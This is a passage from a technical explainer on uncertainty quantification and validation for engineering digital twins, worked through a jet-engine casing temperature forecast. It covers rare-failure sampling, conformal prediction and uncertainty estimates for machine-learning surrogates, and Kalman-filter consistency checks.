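p ≈ (1 ÷ N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × π(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. In the easiest case, failure occurs when one normally distributed input lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of one in a million. If the analyst centres q on the failure threshold, about half the runs fail, and a run exactly at the threshold counts as about 1/80,000 of a failure. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

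Real failure regions have unknown and often complicated shapes. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) developed a method that learns the region's shape in batches. After each batch of runs, it updates a surrogate of the model and uses the surrogate to choose where to draw the next batch. On a test function with two inputs and a failure probability of 0.0091%, the estimate settled after about 200 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.1 million runs for a relative error of 10%. The test function was purely mathematical, and engineering models usually have more inputs.

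The test function has four separate failure regions, and the five starting runs missed three of them. If an importance sampler never samples a region, it omits that region's contribution to the failure probability, so the estimate can look stable but be too low. Renganathan and Booth guard against this by drawing a slowly shrinking share of runs from the original distribution throughout. Their method found all four regions within 45 runs.

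### Using cheap models to save expensive runs

A twin often has several models of the same thing, such as a casing model with a fine grid, one with a coarse grid and a surrogate. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews ways to combine them so that most runs use the faster models, while the slowest model keeps the answer accurate.

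One way is to use the cheap model as a control variate, which corrects for bad luck in a small sample. The estimate is

p ≈ A + β × (B − C)

A is the fraction of failures in a small set of runs of the slow model. C is the fraction when the fast model runs on the same inputs, and B is the fraction in a much larger set of fast-model runs. β is a weight, not the machine's efficiency. If the fast model exceeds the limit in 6% of the small set but only 5% of the large one, the small set contains, by chance, too many hot cases, and the formula lowers the estimate. B and C are equal on average, so bias in the fast model does not bias the result.

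Chaudhuri and Willcox give a formula for the saving. With one cheap model and the best division of the budget, the mean squared error, compared with spending the whole budget on the expensive model, is

[√(1 − ρ²) + √(c × ρ²)]²

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' outputs and c is the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of an expensive one.

| Correlation ρ | Relative cost c | Remaining squared error |
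|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/100 | 84% |
| 0.95 | 1/100 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 1/1,000 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1/100 | 6% |

With a remaining error of 6%, the same accuracy takes about a seventeenth of the computing time. Making the fast model ten times faster helps less than raising its correlation with the slow model from 0.95 to 0.99. The review refers to earlier work that reduced computing time by orders of magnitude. According to the formula, such reductions require a fast model that follows the slow one very closely.

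For a failure probability, the correlation that matters is between the two models' classifications of safe or failed, not between their temperatures. If a fast casing model always predicts exactly 30 °C less than the detailed model, their temperatures correlate perfectly. But if the detailed model's forecasts have a mean of 560 °C and a standard deviation of 25 °C, and the failure limit is 600 °C, the classifications have a correlation of only 0.21 and the fast model saves almost no computation. Lowering the fast model's limit to 570 °C would restore the saving, but this requires knowing the bias.

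Importance sampling can also use faster, less accurate models to choose which inputs to sample. The slower model is still used to determine whether each run fails, so a poor fast model wastes runs but does not bias the answer, as long as q gives some probability to every input that could occur. A third approach, active learning, builds a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty, then chooses each new run, and which model to use for it, to reduce uncertainty about the boundary between safe and failed conditions. Far from the boundary, a rough model is good enough, because a casing at 450 °C is safe even if the figure is off by 40 °C.

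Digital twins repeat the same analysis after each flight or change in conditions. Chaudhuri and Willcox suggest using earlier runs and surrogates as another source of information that takes little compute. This can work if the new case still resembles the old ones.

### Which source matters most

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of a prediction Y among its uncertain inputs. The first-order index of input Xᵢ is

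Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average prediction when Xᵢ has a known value and everything else varies. The index is therefore the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of Xᵢ. O'Hagan recommends this analysis for deciding where further research would be most useful.

First-order indices can miss the effect of inputs that act together. Suppose a temperature change is the product of two independent inputs that vary evenly around zero, such as the deviations of a seal gap and a gas pressure from their normal values. Knowing either input alone leaves the average change at zero, so both first-order indices are zero, even though the two inputs cause all the variation. The total index includes this joint effect. It is the share of the variance that would remain if every input except Xᵢ were known, and in this example it is 1 for both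 inputs.

The indices measure how much each input contributes to the variance, which can differ from how much it contributes to risk. An input that rarely departs from its normal value, but departs far when it does, may add little to the variance and still cause most of the failures. Analysts can apply the same formulas to the outcome, safe or failed, instead of the temperature, but this takes many more runs.

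### When no distribution can be defended

All these methods need a probability distribution for every uncertain quantity, but sometimes there isn't enough information to choose one. For example, a supplier may guarantee only that a seal gap is between 0.2 and 0.6 mm. If an analyst assumes that every value in that range is equally likely, the calculation depends on an assumption that the guarantee doesn't support.

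Interval analysis uses only the limits of each input to find the lowest and highest predictions that any permitted combination can produce. If three effects could each change the casing's temperature by up to 20 °C either way, the interval is ±60 °C. Treating the 20 °C limits as two standard deviations of independent normal distributions gives a 95% range of only about ±35 °C, because large errors seldom coincide. The wider range is right if something could make large errors coincide.

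Imprecise probability lies between these approaches and uses a set of distributions instead of one. If engineers can justify a normal distribution centred on 560 °C but know only that its standard deviation is between 10 and 25 °C, the chance of exceeding 600 °C is between 0.003% and 5.5%. Evidence theory assigns weights to intervals instead of single values. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% weight to a peak between 550 and 590 °C and a 30% weight to one between 570 and 610 °C. The "belief" in failure is zero because neither interval lies wholly above the 600 °C limit, and the "plausibility" of failure is 30% because only the second interval extends above it.

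Thelen and colleagues found that probabilistic methods are more common than these alternatives in digital twins. One reason to prefer a single distribution is that the operator has to make a decision, and a range from 0.003% to 5.5% may not settle it. But if a rule caps the probability of failure, the upper end of the range is the figure to compare with the cap. If only the upper end exceeds the cap, the operator knows that the available evidence is not enough to show that the engine is safe, which would not be clear from a single number in the middle of the range.

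### The casing forecast, completed

Corrected for the 12 °C error found on the rig, the flight forecast is 572 °C and the margin is 28 °C. Three uncertainties remain:

- 5 °C for the correction, from the validation test
- 10 °C for the operating inputs, such as the gas temperature on the next flight
- 10 °C for extrapolation, because the flight will be hotter than any test and the model's error may be different there

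If the three uncertainties are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(5² + 10² + 10²) = 15 °C. The limit is 28 °C above the prediction, which is 28 ÷ 15 = 1.87 standard deviations. With a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit is 3.1%, so under the 1% rule the operator should shut the engine down.

An analyst who ignored discrepancy would have forecast 560 °C with only the 10 °C of uncertainty from the operating inputs, and found a risk of 0.003%, about a thousand times smaller. The shift and the extra spread together account for this difference. Moving the forecast to 572 °C without widening it gives a risk of 0.26%, and widening it to 15 °C without moving it gives 0.38%.

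With a limit of 600 °C, a failure probability counts 601 °C and 700 °C equally as failures. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe the buffered probability of failure, which also reflects how severe the failures are. It is the percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average equals the limit. For the casing, the worst 7.9% of outcomes average 600 °C, so the buffered probability is 7.9%, which is more cautious than the failure probability of 3.1%.

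The correction accounts for 11% of the variance, while the operating inputs and the extrapolation account for 44% each. Better thermometers on the rig would therefore reduce the variance only slightly. Even if the 12 °C correction were known exactly, the risk would fall only to 2.4%. A test under hotter conditions would be more useful, because it would replace the extrapolation with a measurement.

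The result depends on both simplifying assumptions, independence and normality. The correction and the extrapolation concern the same flaw in the model, so their errors may not be independent. If they always rose and fell together, the total standard deviation would be 18 °C and the risk 6.0%. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, lowers the risk from 3.1% to 2.4%. The t distribution's heavier tails make little difference here because the limit is less than two standard deviations away.

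### Conditions that nobody has tested

The 10 °C extrapolation term is the least certain number in the calculation. Setting it to zero lowers the total uncertainty to 11.2 °C and the risk to about 0.6%, so the operator would keep the engine running. The decision changes when the term reaches about 4.5 °C. With the heavier-tailed distribution, however, the risk is 1.1% even when the term is zero, so the engine would fail the 1% test whatever the term's value.

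Engineers cannot measure this term, because a measurement under the flight's conditions would make extrapolation unnecessary. They can look for a trend in the errors from earlier tests. If the −12 °C error had followed errors of −6 and −9 °C at two lower, equally spaced gas temperatures, a straight line would suggest an error of −15 °C one step higher. But the straight line is also an assumption, and the simple machine shows how a model that fits the data well can fail outside their range. Engineers can also vary doubtful assumptions in the model, such as how it treats heat radiation, and see how much the forecast changes. This shows the effect of the assumptions they know about, but not the effect of physics that nobody thought to include.

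The rest is expert judgement, which Bayesian notation makes visible but does not turn into data. The team needs to agree only on whether the term could reasonably exceed 4.5 °C, not that it is exactly 10 °C, and people who know the engine can debate that limit on physical grounds. A report that gives the risk as 0.6% to 3.1%, depending on the extrapolation, is more informative for the operator than one that gives only 3.1%.

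Unknown failure modes are harder still to account for, because they are missing from the calculation. A Monte Carlo simulation can cover every plausible combination of gas temperature, airflow and conductivity, but it will not include the effect of a mechanic fitting the wrong seal unless somebody has added that error to the model. A discrepancy term does not capture the error either, because engineers estimate the term from tests, all of which used the correct seal.

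This limits how small a calculated risk can be and still be meaningful. Suppose a simulation gives a failure probability of one in a million per flight, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engine has a hazard the model omits, which would cause failure on 1% of flights. The omitted hazard adds 1 in 100,000 to the failure probability, ten times the calculated figure. Another 100 million runs would make the calculated figure more precise but would not account for the omitted hazard.

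Operating records include unknown failure modes, because engines fail in service whether or not anyone has modelled the cause, but they support only modest claims about risk. After 30,000 flights without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the risk per flight is below about 1 in 10,000, provided that future flights resemble past ones. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million failure-free flights. Safeguards that do not depend on the model can protect against some of the remaining risk. For example, an alarm on the casing can detect overheating whether the cause is a wrong seal or a hot day, as long as the hot spot is near the sensor.

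## Can the error estimates of machine-learning components be trusted?

The full heat-flow program produced the casing forecast of 572 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 15 °C. If each run takes a minute, an engine controller that has to compare 1,000 throttle settings before choosing one would need almost 17 hours with the full program. A surrogate trained on earlier runs might take a millisecond per setting and finish in a second. This speed is the main reason to put a learned surrogate in a twin. Chen and colleagues note that a twin can do without machine learning if its ordinary methods are already fast enough.

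A surrogate's answers differ from those of the program it approximates. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, call this "code/interpolation uncertainty", and it adds to the errors in the original model. If it has a standard uncertainty of 8 °C and is independent of the other errors, the total standard uncertainty in the casing temperature rises from 15 °C to √(15² + 8²) = 17 °C, and the chance of exceeding 600 °C rises from 3.1% to 5.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra error to noisy training data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable network design and randomness in training. Engineers can usually estimate only the combined effect.

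The surrogate also reproduces the program's errors. If the program's temperatures are 12 °C too low, a surrogate trained on them will also predict temperatures 12 °C too low. Testing it against more runs of the same program will not reveal the error.

### Where the error bars come from

The main methods of estimating a learned model's uncertainty measure different things. A Gaussian process, the distribution over curves used earlier to describe model discrepancy, treats the outputs at similar inputs as correlated. Suppose the temperature under a new condition has a standard deviation of s before training, and a correlation of r with the temperature in a single training run. Training on that run reduces the standard deviation to s√(1 − r²). If s is 30 °C, it falls to 9 °C for a closely related condition (r = 0.95) but only to 26 °C for a more distant one (r = 0.5). The uncertainty therefore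 grows with distance from the training data and is mainly epistemic. Gaussian processes perform poorly with many inputs, so engineers often condense the inputs with a neural network first.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. Disagreement between them indicates epistemic uncertainty. Each network can also predict the scatter in the data, σᵢ², along with its best estimate, μᵢ. For M networks with an average estimate of μ̄, the total variance is

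σ² = (1 ÷ M) × Σ σᵢ² + (1 ÷ M) × Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the aleatory uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic term can be small even if the networks are badly wrong, because they may all have learned the same mistake.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network by randomly switching off some of its internal units on each of, say, 20 passes. It takes less computation to train than an ensemble, but the width of the spread depends on choices such as the proportion of units switched off. More passes give a steadier estimate of that width but do not make the width correct. In an experiment in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026), going beyond 10,000 passes would have had a negligible effect on the uncertainty band.

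Quantile regression trains a network to predict percentiles of the outcome directly. For the 95th percentile, the training penalty is 0.95 for each degree by which the real temperature is above the prediction and 0.05 for each degree by which it is below. The average penalty is lowest when the real temperature exceeds the prediction 5% of the time. The method measures aleatory variation and can represent lopsided scatter, but extreme percentiles are hard to learn because few training cases lie near them.

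Conformal prediction can be applied to any of these models, or to one with no error bars, and sets the width of its intervals from the model's errors on held-out cases. The intervals account for the combined error without dividing it into aleatory and epistemic parts.

Chen and colleagues compared methods on the same synthetic data, which had asymmetric noise, and showed that the error estimates depend on the method chosen. The Gaussian process, dropout and the ensemble mostly gave wider intervals where training data were sparse, but the widths differed substantially between methods. Evidential regression gave symmetric intervals because it assumes bell-shaped noise. Only quantile regression captured the asymmetry.

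The spread among models therefore does not predict physical variability. Suppose uncontrolled changes in airflow make the casing's peak vary by 15 °C from run to run. With enough training data, five networks might agree on the average peak to within 1 °C. An operator who mistook that 1 °C for the likely variation on the next flight would badly underestimate the risk. Chen and colleagues warn that adding separately estimated epistemic and aleatory bounds does not generally solve the problem, because the combined bounds may not have the right coverage.

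### A guarantee from held-out errors

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on one set of cases, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on m other cases with known answers and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
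4. For each new case, report the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 held-out errors and a miss rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the interval uses the 90th smallest error. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any error distribution and however poor the surrogate is, although a poor surrogate gets wide intervals.

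The same counting argument limits the coverage the method can guarantee. A 99.9% interval requires at least 999 held-out cases, because with fewer, k is larger than m and only an infinitely wide interval is guaranteed to reach that coverage. A miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999 cases, which would take almost two years of computing at a minute per run and is infeasible if the cases have to be real flights. When there are too few cases, some software sets k to m, which gives a finite interval without the intended guarantee. With 99 cases, for example, an interval based on the largest error is guaranteed only 99% coverage.

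For the casing, only underestimates are dangerous, so engineers could sort the signed errors instead of their sizes. The largest underestimate in 99 cases, added to the forecast, then gives a limit that the real temperature should exceed at most 1% of the time. But the known answers have to be measured temperatures, because if they come from the heat-flow program, the guarantee covers only the difference between the surrogate and the program.

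In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined conformal prediction with quantile regression to predict the aerodynamic drag of cars. The network's uncorrected range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the simulated drag less often than the intended 90% of the time. They therefore moved each end of the range outwards by an amount based on how far the simulated drag fell outside it on held-out data.

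### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 95% of flights leave from temperate airports and 5% from desert ones. Intervals that cover 94.7% of the temperate flights and none of the desert flights still have 90% coverage overall. The guarantee therefore allows the intervals to miss on every desert flight, where the engine is closest to its limit.

In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) describe a physical reason for such uneven errors. They studied the critical heat flux in nuclear reactor cooling, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface effectively. Their 22,872 measurements cover two failure mechanisms with very different statistical patterns. They warn that a model can be overconfident in the transition between the two, and that conformal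 prediction adjusts the intervals without changing what the model has learned. The team favours training the network for coverage from the start, so that its intervals widen where the physics is more variable. This can distribute coverage more evenly, but conformal prediction provides the stricter statistical guarantee.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that, for continuous errors, the coverage obtained from one particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 cases and a 90% target, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and about one calibration set in six gives less than 87% coverage. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. Jia and colleagues found more variation in repeated trials, where the coverage of their drag intervals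 had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. They reduced it to 3.1 points with cross-validation, which trains models on different parts of the data and measures each model's errors on the cars left out of its training.

The guarantee also requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) gives the usual example, a new case drawn from the same distribution as the calibration cases. An engine breaks this condition immediately when it operates at a hotter airport and gradually as it wears out.

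### Coverage inside and outside the training range

Researchers already knew that error estimates calibrated on familiar data are less reliable when the data change. A much-cited benchmark of this problem dates from 2019, and experiments from 2026 measure the effect for engineering surrogate models.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA compared three methods of estimating the uncertainty in neural networks' predictions. They trained networks on 3,252 simulated fastbacks (cars with sloping rear ends) to predict the air pressure and friction over the surface. They then multiplied each method's uncertainty by a constant for each output, fitted on 100 other fastbacks. They tested the resulting intervals, which were meant to cover 95% of surface points, on 100 new cars of each body style.

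| Method | Fastbacks, before rescaling | Fastbacks, after | Notchbacks, after | Estate cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Five-network ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Without rescaling, the dropout intervals missed almost half the points. The Gaussian process did much better, mostly because it included a separate term for leftover error. The part of its uncertainty that depends on distance from the training data had a standard deviation only about a tenth of the total.

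After rescaling, coverage remained fairly good for the unfamiliar body styles, but the uncertainty increased less than the error. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error was 35% larger than on fastbacks, while its stated uncertainty was only 11% larger. No constant multiplier can correct this, because it scales the uncertainty for both groups by the same factor.

A second test used simulated wing sections. The training data covered angles to the airflow from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and the test cases extended up to 2.5 degrees beyond that range in either direction. Within the training range, both methods' uncertainty estimates were close to correct even before rescaling. Outside it, typical errors were 4.7 times the stated uncertainty for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. If the errors were normally distributed, intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes would cover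 about 33% and 66%, respectively. Dropout looks better partly because its predictions were already much less accurate than the Gaussian process's inside the training range.

In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) found that conformal prediction intervals failed outside the training range. The paper tested two surrogate models that predict the electrical impedance of an electrode in heart tissue. One used only the ratio of blood to tissue conductivity, and the other also used the electrode's length. Dovelos set 90% intervals using 20 held-out cases for one surrogate and 24 for the other. Inside the training range, the intervals covered 5 of 6 test cases for one surrogate and 12 of 12 for the other. Outside it, they covered none of 14, and the errors were at least nine times the intervals' half-width.

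The samples are small, so even 12 successes out of 12 show, at 95% confidence, only that coverage is above 78%. But no successes in 14 put coverage below about 20%, far from the intended 90%. The intervals failed because they were based on the tiny errors inside the range, which made them extremely narrow. Errors outside the range were still modest, at 2.8% or less, when Dovelos calculated the impedance from the predicted voltage field, but they were 19% to 140% when one of the networks predicted the impedance directly.

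Intervals can also fail inside the training range. In a third test, Tangsali and colleagues predicted how far parts of a car's structure move in a simulated crash. The designs differed only in the thickness of 33 components, and all those tested lay within the range sampled for training. After rescaling, the 95% intervals covered 93% of the displacements in the full simulations for the Gaussian process and 98% for dropout. But in two of the seven test crashes, in which the structure rebounded strongly, the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large as in the other five, while its stated uncertainty was almost the same. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large, and its stated uncertainty was 17% smaller. Seven crashes are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that overall coverage can be close to 95% even when the stated uncertainty doesn't rise with the error in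 some cases.

All these tests compared surrogates with simulations, so they measured only the error that the surrogates added. Coverage of real temperatures or real crashes could be lower.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A model whose error estimates are inaccurate outside its training range may still be able to detect inputs from outside that range. In 2022, Thelen and colleagues rated Gaussian processes as strong at detecting such inputs and ensembles and dropout as weak. Newer results are less consistent.

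Tangsali and colleagues scored each method's detection by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. On estate cars, the ensemble scored 88%, the Gaussian process 72% and dropout 65%. On notchbacks, whose shape is closer to that of fastbacks, all three scored between 45% and 56%, so they hardly distinguished the two styles. The researchers did not test an ensemble on the wing sections, where the distance-based part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty scored 91% and dropout 77%.

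The Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on the network that condenses its inputs. If that network gives an estate car almost the same internal description as a fastback, the distance between them nearly disappears and the uncertainty stays low. In the wing result, the Gaussian process gave unfamiliar angles much higher uncertainty than familiar ones, yet its error bars there were several times too small. An uncertainty estimate can therefore be good enough to flag unfamiliar inputs but too inaccurate to use as an error bar.

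### Does built-in physics help?

A physics-informed network learns from equations as well as data. During training, it minimises

data error + λ × violation of the equations

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Training can penalise violations even under conditions with no data, so a casing surrogate that respects the conservation of energy has less freedom to produce absurd temperatures there. Lwele and Chikweto (2026), in *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches*, rate such networks as needing less data than ordinary deep learning and being easier to interpret. A hybrid model goes further and keeps the physics program, using machine learning only to correct it.

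The equations in a physics-informed network help only as far as they are correct. If they omit a leak of hot gas, predictions that satisfy them perfectly will omit it too. Training also penalizes violations of the equations but doesn't prevent them, so a prediction can violate a conservation law slightly, or badly in a region that training rarely checked. Thelen and colleagues say that physics reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs only to some degree. Lwele and Chikweto rate the maturity of uncertainty quantification for physics-informed networks as low, the same as for ordinary deep learning.

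For some problems, physics can provide guaranteed bounds for each prediction. Dovelos had the surrogate predict both a voltage field with the correct values at the electrode and ground, and a current field that conserves charge exactly. By classical energy principles, the voltage field's energy gives a lower bound on the impedance, and the current field's energy gives an upper bound. A separate program computed both bounds, and the true value lay between them in all 32 tests, inside and outside the training range. The gap between the bounds was at most 0.0021% of the impedance inside the range and 0.3% to 25% outside it, so its width showed how far to rely on each prediction.

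This result is much stronger than average coverage, but it applies to a narrower class of problems. The proof requires a particular type of linear, steady physics, and the bounds apply to the solution of the stated equations, so they can't be used to detect errors in the equations themselves. The bounds can also be too wide to use. For a larger network that predicted the value at every grid point separately, they were more than 1,000 times as wide as the impedance itself, even though the network's errors at those points were small. The check takes about a second, while the smaller surrogates make predictions in a millisecond, so a controller that needs 1,000 answers a second could check only a few of them.

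### Testing a learned component

For a safety decision, engineers should check coverage separately in each operating region, such as hot-day take-offs, cruise and shutdown, because an overall figure is not enough. This takes a lot of data. With 100 test cases in a region, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points. Showing at 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99% takes about 300 cases without a miss. Engineers can also calibrate each region separately, which gives each its own coverage guarantee, but even a 90% interval needs at least nine held-out cases per region.

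A test of error estimates should use the quantity of interest. Intervals that contain the true temperature at 90% of the points on a casing might miss it at the hottest 10%, including the peak. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) therefore reports a "failure rate" for local under-coverage alongside average coverage. Jia and colleagues found that calibrating by whole car instead of by surface point made the intervals wider but more reliable for individual cars.

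Treating errors at different points as independent can also understate the uncertainty in a quantity calculated from many points, such as drag. Tangsali and colleagues first calculated the uncertainty in drag this way, then recalculated it from each network's complete prediction. For the ensemble, the second figure was 15 to 22 times as large, because errors that extend over a whole region do not cancel. Tangsali and colleagues recommend separate data for choosing the model, calibrating it, testing it under familiar conditions and testing it under the changes expected in service.

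Engineers should separately test the detection of unfamiliar inputs, using cases they know are unfamiliar, including some that differ only slightly from the training data. Detection should not rely only on the model's stated uncertainty, which failed to flag the notchbacks and the rebounding crashes. The twin should also compare current conditions with those in the surrogate's training runs, as it does with its validation tests, and check the forecast against the nearest thermometer.

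The twin then needs a fallback. If there is a minute to spare, it can run the full program, provided the conditions lie within that program's own domain of validation. An engine controller usually has less time, so it might use a cautious temperature limit worked out in advance, or reduce thrust and alert the crew. Reducing thrust can be dangerous during take-off, so engineers have to test the fallback as carefully as the surrogate. They should also run the full program on a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, because the detector's own output cannot show which cases it missed.

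## How can a twin stay valid while its system changes?

Suppose engineers have thoroughly tested the casing twin, including its surrogate, and approved it. Five hundred flights later, deposits have narrowed the cooling passages, a mechanic has replaced a thermometer and the supplier has updated the software. The engineers tested an earlier state of both the engine and the software, and each kind of change affects different parts of the evidence behind their approval.

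| Change | Casing example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | deposits narrow the cooling passages | parameters, then validation |
| Repair | a new seal closes a gas leak | any correction learned with the old seal |
| Replaced sensor | the new thermometer reads 4 °C higher | sensor uncertainty and everything calibrated with the old one |
| Software update | the solver takes longer time steps | code and solution verification |
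| New task | predicting cracks instead of peak temperature | validation for the new quantity of interest |

The National Academies concluded that VVUQ for a digital twin has to be "a continual process" that adapts to such changes. They found a gap between the problems researchers have studied for ordinary simulations and those that twins will raise, and called for research on continual verification, continual validation, predictions beyond the available data, and methods that still work for twins built from many programs. They also said that researchers still need to establish how much of VVUQ can run automatically while a twin is in use. Mertens and Denil quote a survey that found a "vanishingly low" number of publications on checking twins against their counterparts during operation.

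### One Bayesian update

Updating keeps a twin close to its counterpart but can hide a problem. For example, a fouling factor might describe how much deposits impede the casing's cooling, where 1.00 is the amount expected at the engine's age. Before a flight, the twin's estimate is 1.00. Temperature readings from the flight imply a value of 1.50. Both values have a standard uncertainty of 0.10.

The Bayesian calibration used earlier for the heat-transfer coefficient applies here too, except that the twin repeats it after every flight. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) gives the formulas for combining an estimate x₁ with a measurement x₂, whose standard uncertainties are σ₁ and σ₂:

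K = σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²)

new estimate = x₁ + K × (x₂ − x₁)

new variance = (1 − K) × σ₁²

The two uncertainties are equal, so K is 0.5. The new estimate is 1.25, and its standard uncertainty is √(0.5 × 0.10²), or 0.07.

The stated uncertainty has shrunk even though the prediction and the measurement disagree badly. They differ by 0.50, and the expected standard deviation of that difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14, so they are 3.5 standard deviations apart. If both uncertainties were right, a gap this large would occur about once in 2,500 updates. The formula for the new variance doesn't include the measured value, so the stated uncertainty would be ± 0.07 even if the readings had implied a fouling factor of 5.

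The compromise estimate of 1.25 is also poor under either likely explanation. It is too low by 3.5 times its standard uncertainty if deposits have raised the factor to 1.50, and too high by the same amount if the thermometer is faulty and the factor is still 1.00.

Engineers can catch this by checking the prediction error before the update. The usual measure is the normalised innovation squared, for which *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) gives the general formula. ("Innovation" is the technical name for the prediction error.) For a single measurement it is

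(x₂ − x₁)² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 0.25 ÷ 0.02 = 12.5

If the stated uncertainties are correct and the errors are normally distributed, this number averages 1 and exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time. At 12.5, the twin should withhold the update and flag it for investigation.

### The same step, flight after flight

The Kalman filter, described earlier for engine health, extends this calculation to many quantities and many time steps. Each update is again a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement, as *State Estimation* (2026) explains. Between flights, the filter increases the variance to allow for wear that its model does not predict. It can also estimate a slowly changing parameter, such as the fouling factor.

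The allowance for unpredicted wear strongly affects how quickly the estimate follows a sudden change. If the allowance is zero, the standard uncertainty falls to 0.01 after 99 readings, and K falls to about 1%. A sudden rise of 0.50 in the real fouling factor would then move the estimate by only 0.005 on the next flight. If the allowance has a standard deviation of 0.05 per flight, K settles at 0.39, and the estimate captures 92% of the same rise within five flights. However, the standard uncertainty then never falls below about 0.06, no matter how many readings arrive.

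Engineers can test these settings by averaging the normalised innovation squared over many flights. An average well above 1 per measured quantity means the filter is overconfident or biased, and one well below 1 means it is too cautious. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) adds that a filter whose uncertainties match its real errors also weights the model and the measurements correctly.

This test can mislead if the filter discards readings that are too far from its prediction, a common protection against bad data. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns against applying the usual limits to the readings that remain. If a filter with correct uncertainties rejects everything beyond two standard deviations, the test's average over the accepted readings is about 0.77 instead of 1, so an average of 1 would suggest that the filter is overconfident. Engineers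 should include the rejected readings in the test.

### Replaying real operation

Checking a model's prediction of the next reading gives little evidence of how well it can forecast an entire flight. To test longer forecasts, engineers can replay real operation by feeding the recorded throttle settings and air temperatures into the model while withholding the casing temperatures. They then compare the model's predicted casing temperatures with the measured ones. To judge the result, they need a measure of error and a threshold above which the model counts as invalid.

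Mertens and Denil tested a version of this method on a laboratory gantry crane, about a tenth the size of those that unload container ships. For each move of the container, their software simulated the crane's planned path and, after the move, compared the simulation with the measurements. It used five error metrics, covering the cart's position, its speed and the swing of the container. They set the threshold for each metric at its highest value in ten normal runs.

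They wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would stop the cart from reaching its usual speed. Tightening screws on the cart proved too hard to reverse exactly, so they left the crane unchanged and instead raised the model's top speed by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, and did ten runs at each setting. The smallest mismatch each measure detected was as follows.

| Measure of error | Position | Speed | Swing |
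|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean error in standard deviations | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | not reliable |
| Maximum relative error | not reliable | large faults only | large faults only |
| Total error in standard deviations | not reliable | not reliable | not reliable |

All five measures had worked in an earlier simulation of a different fault, a rope of the wrong length. Success in simulation was therefore a poor guide to which measures would work on the real crane. Mertens and Denil suspect that their substitute for worn bearings contributed to the failures. The crane's controller plans each move with the same model, so changing the model also changed the crane's path, and the old thresholds may not have suited the new path. For the same reason, the detection limits may differ for a crane whose bearings are actually worn.

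Ten normal runs are also too few for a reliable threshold. An eleventh normal run of the same kind has a 1 in 11 chance of producing the highest value of all, so each measure has a false-alarm rate of about 9%. Monitoring several measures raises the rate further unless the software requires some of them to agree, as Mertens and Denil suggest.

A threshold based on normal runs shows when the model's error is unusual, but not whether it is dangerous. In their review of digital twins, Chen and colleagues point out that a model's error may be only weakly linked to the performance of the whole system, and that a threshold may stop being suitable after an update. An operator with a 28 °C margin needs an alarm before the error uses up that margin, whether or not the error is statistically unusual.

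### The cost of false alarms

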